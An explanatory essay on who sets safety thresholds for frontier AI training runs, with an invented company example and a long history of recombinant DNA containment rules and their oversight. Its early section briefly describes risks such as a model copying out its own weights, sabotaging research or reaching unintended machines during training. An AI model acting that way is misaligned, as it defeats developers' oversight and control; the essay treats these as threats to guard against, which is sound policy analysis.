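# Who sets safety thresholds for frontier AI training runs: self-regulation or external oversight

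## What is a safety threshold for a training run, and who can set it?

A safety threshold for a training run is a limit, set in advance, beyond which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model must add protections before continuing, or stop. The limit may concern the amount of computation used to build the model, what the model can do, or the harm people expect from it. Developers themselves have written most of the capability limits for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Some governments now require developers to follow their published limits, and a few have written their own figures into law.

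### What happens in a training run

A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. In pre-training, a program feeds the model large amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the data better. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks such as fixing faulty software, a scoring procedure marks each attempt, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training can use thousands of specialised chips for months. Developers save snapshots of the weights during training and test them; the *Safety Security Framework* (2025), for example, sets trigger points for lighter and fuller tests throughout development. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counts the start of a large training run among the few "go/no-go decisions" that much of the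 risk could come from.

A snapshot is already a working model, and developers use it as one. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes Anthropic's account of how its staff used several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for about six months before the public heard of it.

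A model can be dangerous well before its release. Someone may steal the weights and retrain the model to drop its refusals, using computers the developer does not control. Delaney and colleagues worry mainly about theft by insiders, because they think an unreleased model is no easier for an outside hacker to steal than a released one. An employee may also misuse the model without stealing it. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that internal systems can also receive permissions that no customer gets, such as the ability to launch training runs.

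The remaining danger comes from the model's own actions. During reinforcement learning, a model often runs code and operates tools, and a gap in the test environment may let it reach machines its developer never meant it to use. Chan (2025) points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a model could try to copy out its own weights or sabotage research during training. A test scheduled for the week before release would be too late to prevent this.

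### Compute, capability and risk

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value of some quantity receives more scrutiny. The choice of quantity matters because those a developer can measure early and easily tend to be only distantly related to actual harm.

A compute threshold is a set amount of training arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act places heavier duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can calculate the figure before the run begins, without testing the model. Twenty thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for thirty days, come to about 2 × 10^25. But *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that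 this figure is of little use for predicting what the model will be able to do, because better data, a better design or a more efficient algorithm can produce a more capable model from the same computation. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which stronger protections are required. Anthropic, for example, has used the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at the company. This kind of threshold is more closely tied to harm, and testers can check it on a snapshot of the model, though only once that snapshot exists. A test understates the danger if the testers fail to draw out everything the model can do. It can also overstate the danger. Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled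 they are, whether they can get access to it and how well society has prepared, none of which a test score measures.

A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Their equivalent for AI would cap the increase in the probability that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage, but they don't specify the increase or the amount. Risk thresholds address what people actually care about and make it possible to compare cyber and biological dangers in the same units. But nobody can yet produce a reliable risk estimate for frontier AI, and a company that must stay under a risk limit has a reason to produce a low estimate.

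They propose letting the risk limit inform the capability limit. A developer or regulator first chooses how much risk is acceptable, then traces how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without added protections. That level becomes the capability threshold, which testers use day to day.

Any estimate of added risk also needs a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body of large developers, describes two. A developer can compare its model with the state of the world at a fixed date, which keeps the standard steady but may hold the developer back while less careful rivals proceed. Or it can count only the risk its model adds to that of tools already available. Under the second method, each model in a series may add little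 enough risk to pass while the total rises substantially, which the Forum calls "risk creep".

### Safeguards and the documents that describe them

A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk once a model reaches a threshold. Isolation, monitoring and tighter protection of the weights can all work during a run. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps less at that stage, because staff may be working with versions that refuse nothing.

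Containment means the barriers that keep what is being studied inside its research setting. A microbe may be kept in a sealed cabinet, or weakened so that it cannot survive outside the laboratory. A model may be kept on a group of computers with no route to the internet.

Developers publish their thresholds, and the safeguards tied to them, in a document called a safety framework. The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual structure as "if-then", meaning that if a model shows a certain ability, the developer must take certain measures. Typically, a capability threshold first triggers closer assessment, and a second criterion then determines whether the developer, with its safeguards in place, may train the model further or deploy it.

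A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For a training run, the developer might argue that work can continue on a particular set of computers because the barriers held when a hired team attacked them and only twelve named people can copy the weights. If the developer moves the run to other computers, it needs a new argument.

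### Four jobs inside one phrase

Setting a safety threshold involves several tasks. Somebody has to write the limit, measure whether the model has reached it, decide what follows, and enforce that decision, and these need not all be the same person or body. General risk-management standards already separate much of this work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adapts a scheme from those standards in which planning sets the criteria, analysis gathers evidence on likelihood and consequences, evaluation compares the results with the criteria, and mitigation reduces the risk. The scheme describes how an organisation manages risk, and it has no separate stage for compelling an unwilling organisation to do so.

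Each job can sit with the developer or with someone else.

| | Writes the limit | Measures | Decides what follows | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Publishes a safety framework | Tests its own snapshots | Continues, pauses or adds safeguards | Cuts the run off from its chips |
| External evaluator or auditor | Drafts a standard that developers adopt | Tests a snapshot or checks the developer's evidence | Grants or refuses a certificate, where a rule demands one | Withdraws the certificate |
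| Legislature | Puts a figure in a statute | Summons witnesses and documents | Fixes the consequence in advance | Bans the activity or cuts off public money |
| Regulator | Issues a limit under powers from a statute | Sends inspectors | Gives or withholds permission | Fines the developer or orders a halt |
| Court | Rules on what reasonable care requires | Hears experts and weighs their evidence | Grants or refuses an injunction | Punishes a breach of its order |

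Not all of these arrangements exist for AI, but several have working models in other fields. Kwon and Casper mention the American nuclear regulator, whose inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. A body may also do only one job and have no say in the rest, as when an evaluator carefully measures a model but the developer decides what to do next. From here on, self-regulation means that developers write the rules, judge whether they have met them and decide what follows. External oversight means that an outside body does at least one of those jobs and has some power to make the developer heed it.

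### A worked example

Larkfield, an invented company, is halfway through reinforcement learning on a new model. Under its safety framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it completes 60 of 100 simulated break-ins to company networks without human help. Larkfield must then move the run to isolated computers, which would delay it by three weeks.

The latest snapshot completes 54 of the 100 tasks. If the tasks are a fair sample of such break-ins, the standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the model's true rate is plausibly between 44% and 64%. The score was 41 two weeks earlier, and at that pace it will reach 60 in about a week. When one of the testers let the model retry the tasks it failed, it completed 63 in total. The framework doesn't specify how many attempts to allow.

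Under pure self-regulation, Larkfield sets the 60% threshold itself, and its test team chooses whether to use the score of 54% or 63%. Its managers can then move the run at once, continue with closer monitoring and test again in three days, or conclude that 60% was too cautious and raise the threshold to 70%. An outside evaluator may have seen the scores, but its report is only advisory. Enforcement depends on the board, staff who object, and Larkfield's concern for its reputation.

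Now suppose a law requires Larkfield to follow its own framework. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are broadly of this type. Delaney and colleagues note that both require a developer to describe its practices and comply with its plan, but that neither sets a minimum standard for the plan. Larkfield still writes the limit and runs the test, but it has less discretion than before, because a framework that promises isolation at 60% now creates a legal duty at 60%. If managers ignore a score of 63, the state can take them to court. But they can defend the single-attempt score of 54, since the framework doesn't specify the number of attempts, and with no legal minimum they may be able to raise the limit to 70 before the next test. The exact wording also matters a great deal, because Larkfield would not be bound to pause if its framework said "we will consider pausing" instead of "we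 will pause."

When a regulator sets the limit, it decides the threshold and how the model is tested, rather than leaving those choices to the company. Suppose the regulator sets the threshold at 50%, allows two attempts at each task, and sends a licensed evaluator to test a snapshot every two weeks. If the evaluator reports 63%, the run stops until the regulator accepts a safety case. Larkfield may argue that the score exaggerates what the model could do to a real company because nobody was defending the simulated networks. The regulator considers the argument, and if it refuses to let the run resume, Larkfield can go to court, where a judge may suspend or uphold the order.

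For this arrangement to work, the regulator must know that the run exists, but Kwon and Casper find that regulators cannot independently determine which systems a company is running internally. The regulator must also keep its test up to date, or the 50% will eventually measure something that no longer matters. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to allow for changes in both the quantity measured and the threshold value.

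### Why rules on release may not reach training

A limit on training governs whether a run may start or continue, and under what conditions, while a limit on release governs whether outsiders may have access to the model. If Larkfield were banned from selling any model that scores above 60%, it could still train one that scores 90% and use it internally.

Many laws impose duties at release. Kwon and Casper trace this to the regulation of ordinary products, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that the harm comes from customers' use. Article 2 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, and Recital 25 adds that the Act's provisions should not apply to product-oriented research, testing and development before that point. On a plain reading, the Act does not cover a model still in training.

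The plain reading becomes less certain once staff start using the model for their work. Pistillo points to recital 97, which treats a model as on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, and he regards it as an open question whether internal use counts. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) found a similar ambiguity elsewhere in the word "deploy", which in most cases could cover more than a public or commercial release. These arguments all depend on the model being used, so they help less with a snapshot that nobody has used yet.

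A release rule can still influence training indirectly, since a developer that expects to account for its model at release has a reason to test it earlier. But the rule doesn't specify when to test during training. Because a model changes continuously as it trains, a limit on training has to specify when someone must check it, whether after a set number of days, a set amount of computation, or a jump in some score. The California and New York laws do address internal use, and by default they call for a summary of its risks every three months. Larkfield's model gained 13 points in two weeks, so a change that large could happen between summaries.

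## How did biologists set containment levels for recombinant DNA, and why did they lower them?

Biologists wrote limits for their own experiments almost fifty years before AI developers did. The experiments joined DNA from two sources and put this recombinant DNA into a living cell, which copied it each time the cell divided. Most early work used *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium. The new DNA was carried into the cell by a vector, either a small ring of bacterial DNA (a plasmid) or a virus that infects bacteria (a phage). Nobody had seen the technique cause harm. The biologists could describe the danger but not measure it, and they chose to start with strict limits and relax them as they learned more.

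### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

The controversy began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack of the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned Berg to object, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Pollack thought it reckless to combine SV40 with *E. coli*, because the virus made human cells in culture look like tumour cells and the bacterium lives in the human gut.

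A more general warning followed in 1973, when scientists at a Gordon Conference, a small specialist meeting, voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazard. The Academy appointed a committee under Berg. In July 1974 its members published a letter asking scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off certain experiments, chiefly those that would give bacteria new toxin or antibiotic-resistance genes or DNA from animal viruses. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, they also used the letter to ask the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to appoint a committee to write guidelines, and to call for an international conference of scientists.

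That conference took place at Asilomar, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), the 150 attendees included 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 members of the press and 4 lawyers. Most of the rest were molecular biologists. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH later that year, came to think this group was too narrow. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he writes that the people who made the rules had especially lacked advice from experts on infection.

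The organisers of Asilomar also kept the agenda narrow. They focused on laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons, other deliberate misuse and the alteration of human genes. The meeting's conclusions mentioned large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture only as a possible source of serious problems later. The resulting scale therefore ranked experiments by what might happen if an organism escaped, and did not account for deliberate release. The NIH's advisers considered weapons again in June 1982 and decided against adding a ban because a 1972 international convention already covered them.

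Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, sorted experiments into four classes:

- **Minimal risk** covered hazards that scientists could assess accurately and expected to be very small. Ordinary clinical laboratory practice was enough, which meant lab coats, no eating, and prompt disinfection.
- **Low risk** covered new kinds of organism that were unlikely to be more dangerous than the bacterium receiving the DNA. The laboratory had to restrict access and use safety cabinets for work that might throw droplets into the air.
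- **Moderate risk** covered experiments with a real chance of producing something able to cause disease or disturb the environment. These needed gloves, negative air pressure, and bacteria and vectors with an impaired ability to grow outside the laboratory.
- **High risk** covered work where the consequences could be severe. It needed air locks, showers, treatment of all waste, and rigorously tested weakened organisms.

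Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature counted as minimal risk, and cloning DNA from primates as moderate risk. A few experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that might make a harmful product. Berg and his co-organisers called these assignments interim and admitted that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first."

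### How the 1976 rules assigned a level

The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) first met the day after Asilomar ended. All its original members were scientists. Its draft that summer drew many critical letters, mostly complaining that the rules were too lax, and a second group of members rewrote it. In December 1975 the committee compared three versions and voted on them item by item. Fredrickson later described this as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". After a public hearing and some changes, he issued the NIH Guidelines on 23 June 1976. NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* acknowledged that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced.

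The Guidelines gave each permitted experiment with *E. coli* two containment levels, one for the laboratory and one for the organism. The laboratory levels ran from P1 to P4. P1 was the standard of a hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations. At P3, air flowed inward so that the whole laboratory worked like a giant hood. At P4, scientists reached through glove ports into airtight cabinets, inside an isolated facility with further barriers around it.

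*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes the three organism levels, EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, called K-12, with one of the usual vectors. K-12 does not normally settle in a healthy bowel, though it can survive passing through one. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacterium or its vector further, for example by making the bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory. They also had to show in laboratory tests that a gene carried on the vector would survive elsewhere at a rate of no more than one in 100 million. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates. The RAC reviewed the data for EK2 and EK3 systems, and the NIH director certified those that passed.

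The EK2 limit allowed no more than one bacterium in 100 million to survive. A laboratory accident might involve a thousand bacteria, and at that rate the chance that any would survive is about 1 in 100,000. Ten litres of dense culture, at a billion bacteria per millilitre, contain 10^13, so the same rate would leave 100,000 alive. This helps to explain why ten litres became a separate limit.

The two scales were meant to back each other up. If an organism got past the cabinets, it was supposed to be too weak to survive, and if it proved hardier than expected, the cabinets were supposed to contain it. The required level on each scale depended on the source and purity of the foreign DNA. The strictest requirements applied to "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher breaks up all of an organism's DNA and inserts the fragments at random, without knowing which genes they carry.

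| Source of DNA in a shotgun experiment with *E. coli* K-12 | Required pair in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Frogs, fish and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| The same, from embryos | P2 with EK1 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

The order reflects guesses about two dangers. Primate genes are the most likely to have an effect in a human body, and primate tissue may contain viruses that infect people. Embryonic tissue got a lower level because it is less likely to harbour viruses. Bacteria that trade genes with *E. coli* in nature got the lowest level because an experiment was unlikely to produce a combination that had not already occurred naturally. None of these levels was based on a measured probability of harm. Singer calls the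 hazards and their estimation "conjectural and speculative". Under the Guidelines, levels were therefore to start high and change only on substantial new information.

Six kinds of experiment were off limits altogether:

- using DNA from the more dangerous pathogens or from tumour viruses of moderate risk
- deliberately cloning genes for potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom
- making plant diseases more virulent or able to attack more species
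- releasing any recombinant organism into the environment
- giving a microbe resistance to a drug, if it did not acquire that resistance naturally and the change could undermine treatment
- growing more than ten litres of bacteria with recombinant DNA known to make a harmful product, unless the RAC made an exception

The NIH prohibited some experiments because the damage would be too great if containment failed, even though a P4 laboratory and a weakened bacterium could perhaps have contained most of them. British scientists wrote their own rules the same year and prohibited nothing outright.

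### Primate DNA under the first rules

A university laboratory that wanted to isolate a monkey gene by the shotgun method in early 1977 would have needed one of the few certified EK2 systems and space in one of the country's few P4 facilities. The rules also allowed P3 with EK3, but nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval. The Asilomar recommendations would have allowed the same experiment in a moderate-risk laboratory with weakened bacteria.

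The laboratory could lower the required containment in two ways. If it purified the desired fragment to 99 per cent before joining it to the vector, and showed that the fragment carried no harmful genes, it could drop one step on either scale, for instance to P3 with EK2. The reasoning was that with a purer sample, the laboratory would have far fewer bacteria to search through and so be less likely to pick up something dangerous by accident. If the laboratory instead did the shotgun experiment at P4 and then showed through close study that the resulting clone was harmless, it could continue working with that clone at P2 with EK1. The NIH had to approve this second reduction. According to a footnote in the Guidelines, terms such as "free of harmful genes" were unavoidably vague.

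The rules were also stricter for a piece of viral DNA in *E. coli* than for the whole virus. A scientist could handle whole SV40, or the mouse virus polyoma, under conditions equivalent to P2. But putting even part of an animal virus's DNA into *E. coli* required P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3, until the researcher had cloned the DNA and shown that the harmful regions were missing. The stricter requirement made sense only if a bacterium might carry the viral DNA to places or hosts that the virus could not reach by itself.

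### The evidence for relaxing them

Within six months of the Guidelines' appearance, Fredrickson thought they clearly needed revising. Research was moving quickly, the NIH had to approve every change to an ongoing project, and the 1976 text had no amendment procedure. The scientific case depended mostly on K-12, because most experiments used it.

Much of that case was already available in 1976. Volunteers had swallowed K-12, and it had failed to establish itself. In at least one test, 100 billion particles of lambda, the phage most used as a vector, were ingested and none were found in the faeces. The vectors that the Guidelines allowed could not transfer themselves to another bacterium. For one to spread, K-12 would have to acquire a second plasmid that could move between cells, then use that plasmid to pass the vector to another bacterium. Under conditions resembling nature, researchers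 usually could not detect such transfers.

The RAC had lacked the judgement of people who studied infectious disease. In June 1977 a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, brought them in to review old and new findings on K-12 and its vectors. The evidence included feeding studies and attempts to make K-12 cause disease by giving it genes from bacteria that do. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium must attach to the gut, multiply there, damage its host and pass to other people. K-12 had lost several of the abilities this takes, and adding one or a few genes did not restore them. Talbot, a senior NIH official, reports a consensus that K-12 was harmless and that no insertion of recombinant DNA could turn it into a pathogen.

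Some attendees thought this conclusion went further than the discussion had. They accepted that K-12 itself was unlikely to start an epidemic, but said there had been no such agreement about whether it might pass its new DNA to the hardier *E. coli* already living in people's intestines. Ruling out an epidemic also does not rule out lesser harm, such as a bacterium that makes one laboratory worker ill and then dies out. Defenders of the consensus pointed to the low transfer rates and the need for several unlikely events in sequence. That is a reasonable answer for an accident in a small laboratory, but a weaker one for large industrial cultures, where rare events have many more chances to occur.

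The NIH also wanted a direct test, so two of its virologists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, designed one using polyoma, a virus that does not appear to infect people. Polyoma infects mice very easily, and infected mice make antibodies, so the researchers could expect to detect an infection if a bacterium could deliver a working virus into an animal. They put polyoma DNA into weakened K-12, gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection, and checked the mice for infection. They also injected the recombinant DNA itself, and phages carrying it. Opponents sued to stop the work, but the court ruled for the government in March 1978.

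Mice that received the live bacteria did not become infected. Purified DNA containing a single copy of the viral genome infected mice only if the researchers first cut the viral DNA free of the vector. But when two copies lay end to end, injected DNA or phage could cause infection, though at a far lower rate than the virus itself. Rowe and Martin took this as strong evidence of safety. Their critics pointed to the infections, which showed that cloned DNA could bring a virus into an animal by a route that did not exist in nature. They added that a test with one virus could not show what other genes, such as those for hormones or toxins, would do. Defenders of the work replied that it should be compared with ordinary polyoma research, which the rules already permitted under lighter containment and which exposed people to something far more infectious.

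The reply seems right about viral DNA in K-12, because the experiment removed the main reason for treating a piece of the virus as more dangerous than the whole. The critics were also right that the experiment could not show that every gene or every host was safe. The results appeared in 1979, after the first big revision of the Guidelines, so they may have done more to support later relaxations than that one. Rowe sat on the RAC, so he helped write the rules that his experiment would help to loosen.

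Experience also supported lowering the levels. By 1983, Talbot writes, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones over ten years without anyone demonstrating a hazard. The early years are weaker evidence of safety, because laboratories then did the riskier experiments under strict containment or not at all. The record became more persuasive as containment levels fell and still no one demonstrated a hazard.

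### How the levels came down

The RAC began drafting new rules in January 1977 and published a proposal that September. After another fifteen months of hearings, expert meetings and negotiation with the NIH's parent department, the revised Guidelines came out on 22 December 1978. They generally lowered containment levels and exempted the experiments that looked least hazardous.

The Guidelines also contained a procedure for changing the rules. Anybody could now propose an amendment, which the NIH published at least thirty days before a RAC meeting. The committee discussed it in public and voted, and a responsible official made the final decision. From then until 1982, the NIH amended the Guidelines about every three months.

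The December 1978 revision lowered the containment requirement for shotgun experiments with primate DNA along with the rest, so the laboratory with the monkey gene no longer needed a P4 facility, the most secure kind in the country, which its experiment had required in July 1976. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes the later changes. In January 1980 the NIH lowered physical containment again for many experiments in K-12, and P1 with an EK1 host became sufficient for ordinary cloning of this kind. Many researchers using K-12 also no longer had to send the NIH details of their experiments and dealt only with a committee at their own institution. A further revision in November 1980 reduced the paperwork again and lowered containment for additional hosts. In July 1981, after a letter from representatives of the local committees that had been overseeing the work, the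 NIH exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts from the Guidelines, so the monkey-gene experiment no longer required any federal safety level.

The exemption covered many experiments because roughly 80 per cent of studies used K-12. It followed the evidence fairly closely, since K-12 was the host biologists had examined most thoroughly. Work with toxin genes and less familiar hosts remained under closer control.

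### What made the rules bind

The Guidelines were not law, but they worked because the NIH made compliance a condition of funding. Its staff could not award a grant or contract for recombinant DNA research unless the project conformed to the Guidelines, had passed review, and came with a signed agreement. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes compliance to professional obligation and fear of losing NIH funds. Other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules for the research they funded.

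The principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, estimated its hazard and proposed a pair of containment levels. A biohazards committee at the university, later called an institutional biosafety committee, certified that the facilities, procedures and training were adequate. Then the NIH's study sections, the panels of scientists that judged grant applications on merit, independently assessed the danger and the safeguards. They could refer disagreements to the RAC. The NIH also inspected every P4 facility, and others when it saw a need.

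Investigators could raise the containment level on their own judgement, and had a duty to do so if they thought the listed level was too low. To lower it, they needed approval from both their institution and the NIH. Because grants went to universities rather than individuals, universities were also responsible and had their own reason to stop laboratories from being careless.

Some scientists objected that the NIH was policing research it also funded, which the biochemist Erwin Chargaff called an irreconcilable conflict of interest. Scientists' peers sat on the study sections, and the local committees worked for the institutions they were checking. But another system would have been hard to build as quickly. Grant applications already described the experiments, and the NIH could withhold money without a new law or court case.

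The same arrangement left out private companies, because those without federal grants had no funding to lose. Congress would have had to pass a law to extend the rules to industry, and it did not. In January 1980 the NIH instead added a section on voluntary compliance to the Guidelines. A company could register its experiments, ask what the rules meant, have new hosts and vectors certified, and have the membership of its biosafety committee checked. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their committees.

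Companies also asked permission to exceed ten litres so they could produce human insulin, growth hormone, somatostatin and interferon, although they had no duty to ask and faced no penalty if they didn't. The RAC recommended approval after studying the proposals. NIH approval was probably valuable to a business that would later need to persuade regulators, customers and neighbours that its products were safe. However, concern for trade secrets discouraged companies from disclosing information, and Fredrickson admitted that the NIH had only limited power to protect confidential data sent to the RAC.

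### The proposal for a voluntary code

In April 1981 the RAC considered a proposal by David Baltimore and Allan Campbell to make the Guidelines a voluntary code of laboratory practice for university scientists. Baltimore had signed the 1974 letter and helped to organise Asilomar. The plan would have lowered containment for most remaining experiments and abolished all penalties for breaking the rules, but kept the list of prohibited experiments.

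The RAC referred the plan to a working group, which did not agree that the rules should become voluntary. Baltimore proposed a compromise in September. The committee published a modified version that replaced the prohibitions with warnings against cloning toxin genes or introducing new drug resistance. Susan Gottesman, who chaired the working group, published an alternative three days later. Her proposal would keep the Guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and still require the NIH or a local committee to review certain experiments in advance. The RAC chose her version in February 1982 by 17 votes to 3, and the NIH issued it in April.

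Supporters of a voluntary code argued that the dangers had proved much smaller than feared, so penalties no longer served a purpose. But by 1982 the Guidelines no longer burdened most researchers. Making them voluntary would have done very little for someone cloning ordinary DNA in E. coli K-12, and it would have ended required advance review of the experiments that still worried people, including those with toxin genes.

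There was also a political reason for caution. Several towns and two states had written their own laws, some of which made the NIH Guidelines compulsory, and Fredrickson had earlier named a "Balkanization" of the research among local jurisdictions as one of the most serious threats of the period. If the NIH had stopped requiring anything, local governments might have started writing stricter and less consistent rules. Scientists who had spent the late 1970s resisting outside legislation had good reason to accept the small burden of a short list of mandatory reviews to avoid that.

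## When did outsiders overrule the biologists' own rules?

Outsiders first challenged the biologists' rules on the day the NIH issued them. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set stricter containment levels, and a federal court stopped an experiment that the NIH had approved. The American health secretary changed who would make future decisions by adding more non-scientists to the committee that drafted the rules. Britain included non-scientists on its own committee from the start.

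### Cambridge adds to the Guidelines

Harvard planned to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA work, and a local weekly newspaper exposed the argument about it. The Cambridge City Council held a hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the Guidelines came out, and another on 7 July. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the council then voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments requiring P3 or P4, the two strictest laboratory levels. The council called it a "good faith" moratorium, which suggests it was relying on Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to cooperate. It also voted to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

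James Sullivan, the city manager, chose the members and explained why in a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976). He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the rest. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because the dispute had started among scientists and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who had not taken a side. He picked Cambridge residents instead, including a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board. According to Cambridge Day, none of them had done biological research. However, one was a doctor certified in infectious diseases, expertise the RAC had lacked when it wrote the Guidelines.

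Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board could hire consultants and request laboratory plans and reports from the universities' biohazards committees, but it could only advise the city's health commissioner. Its members worked like a jury, hearing arguments from both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and 25 hours of deliberation. The board unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work.

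The council turned most of the recommendations into law on 7 February 1977, by 9 votes to 0. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH Guidelines compulsory for every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. Companies in Cambridge therefore had a legal duty that companies elsewhere mostly did not. The ordinance also added requirements of its own:

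- Every P3 experiment had to use an organism weakened to at least EK2.
- Nobody could do an experiment that the NIH considered more hazardous than those requiring P3 with EK2.
- Laboratories had to check the purity of their bacterial strains and test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- They had to try to monitor whether the bacteria survived in their workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the city.
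- Each institution's biohazards committee had to include technicians and at least one outsider whom the city's health board had approved.

A new city committee reviewed every proposal and visited laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their facilities.

The ban on the most hazardous work made the monkey-gene experiment of 1977 illegal in Cambridge, because the experiment needed either a P4 laboratory or an EK3 organism. The ban probably had little effect on the universities at first, since the dispute was about P3 work. The clause on relaxation mattered more. If the NIH lowered an experiment's containment level below that of June 1976, the city's committee still had to review and approve the experiment, so the biologists could no longer relax the rules in Cambridge by themselves.

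The city's role lasted much longer than the stricter levels. In 1980 the council revived the review board to study commercial manufacture (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The committee that the ordinance created still exists as the Cambridge Biosafety Committee. But since a 1993 change to the ordinance, amendments to the guidelines count as approved if the health commissioner does not act on them within sixty days (City of Cambridge, 2022, *Recombinant DNA Ordinance*), so a relaxation can take effect without the city's explicit approval, though the city can still object.

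### Congress debates a law

Universities worried that other cities would follow. In an April 1977 letter to Senator Edward Kennedy, the genetics department at Stanford University Medical Center warned that a new debate in every locality would leave reasonable safety standards unsettled. A federal law could have prevented this by setting one national standard. It could also have extended the Guidelines to private companies, which a committee of federal agencies had concluded only a statute could do.

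Senator Dale Bumpers introduced the first bill in February 1977. Fredrickson, the NIH director, counted twelve bills in that Congress. For a while a law seemed very likely. Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that some form of federal legislation would eventually control the research.

Kennedy introduced the government's bill on 1 April and then rewrote it substantially. His version would have created a national commission to license and inspect laboratories. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to the bill, reported that the commission could also revoke licences and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation. According to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, six of the commission's eleven members would have been non-biologists. The bill would have moved the decisions from an agency that funded biology to a body on which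 biologists were a minority.

Scientists fought the bill hard, and the evidence was changing in their favour. Sullivan noted in *Legislative the Laboratories* that some of those who had first raised the alarm now thought the work completely safe and were trying to remove the bill's strictest provisions.

The bills' supporters also disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local rules. Harvard lobbied for an override, and the House bill included one. The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win* quoted a congressional aide who called the House bill "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form", and reported that Kennedy's next bill was expected to leave the override out. Without an override, a university in Cambridge would have faced federal inspectors as well as the city's committee.

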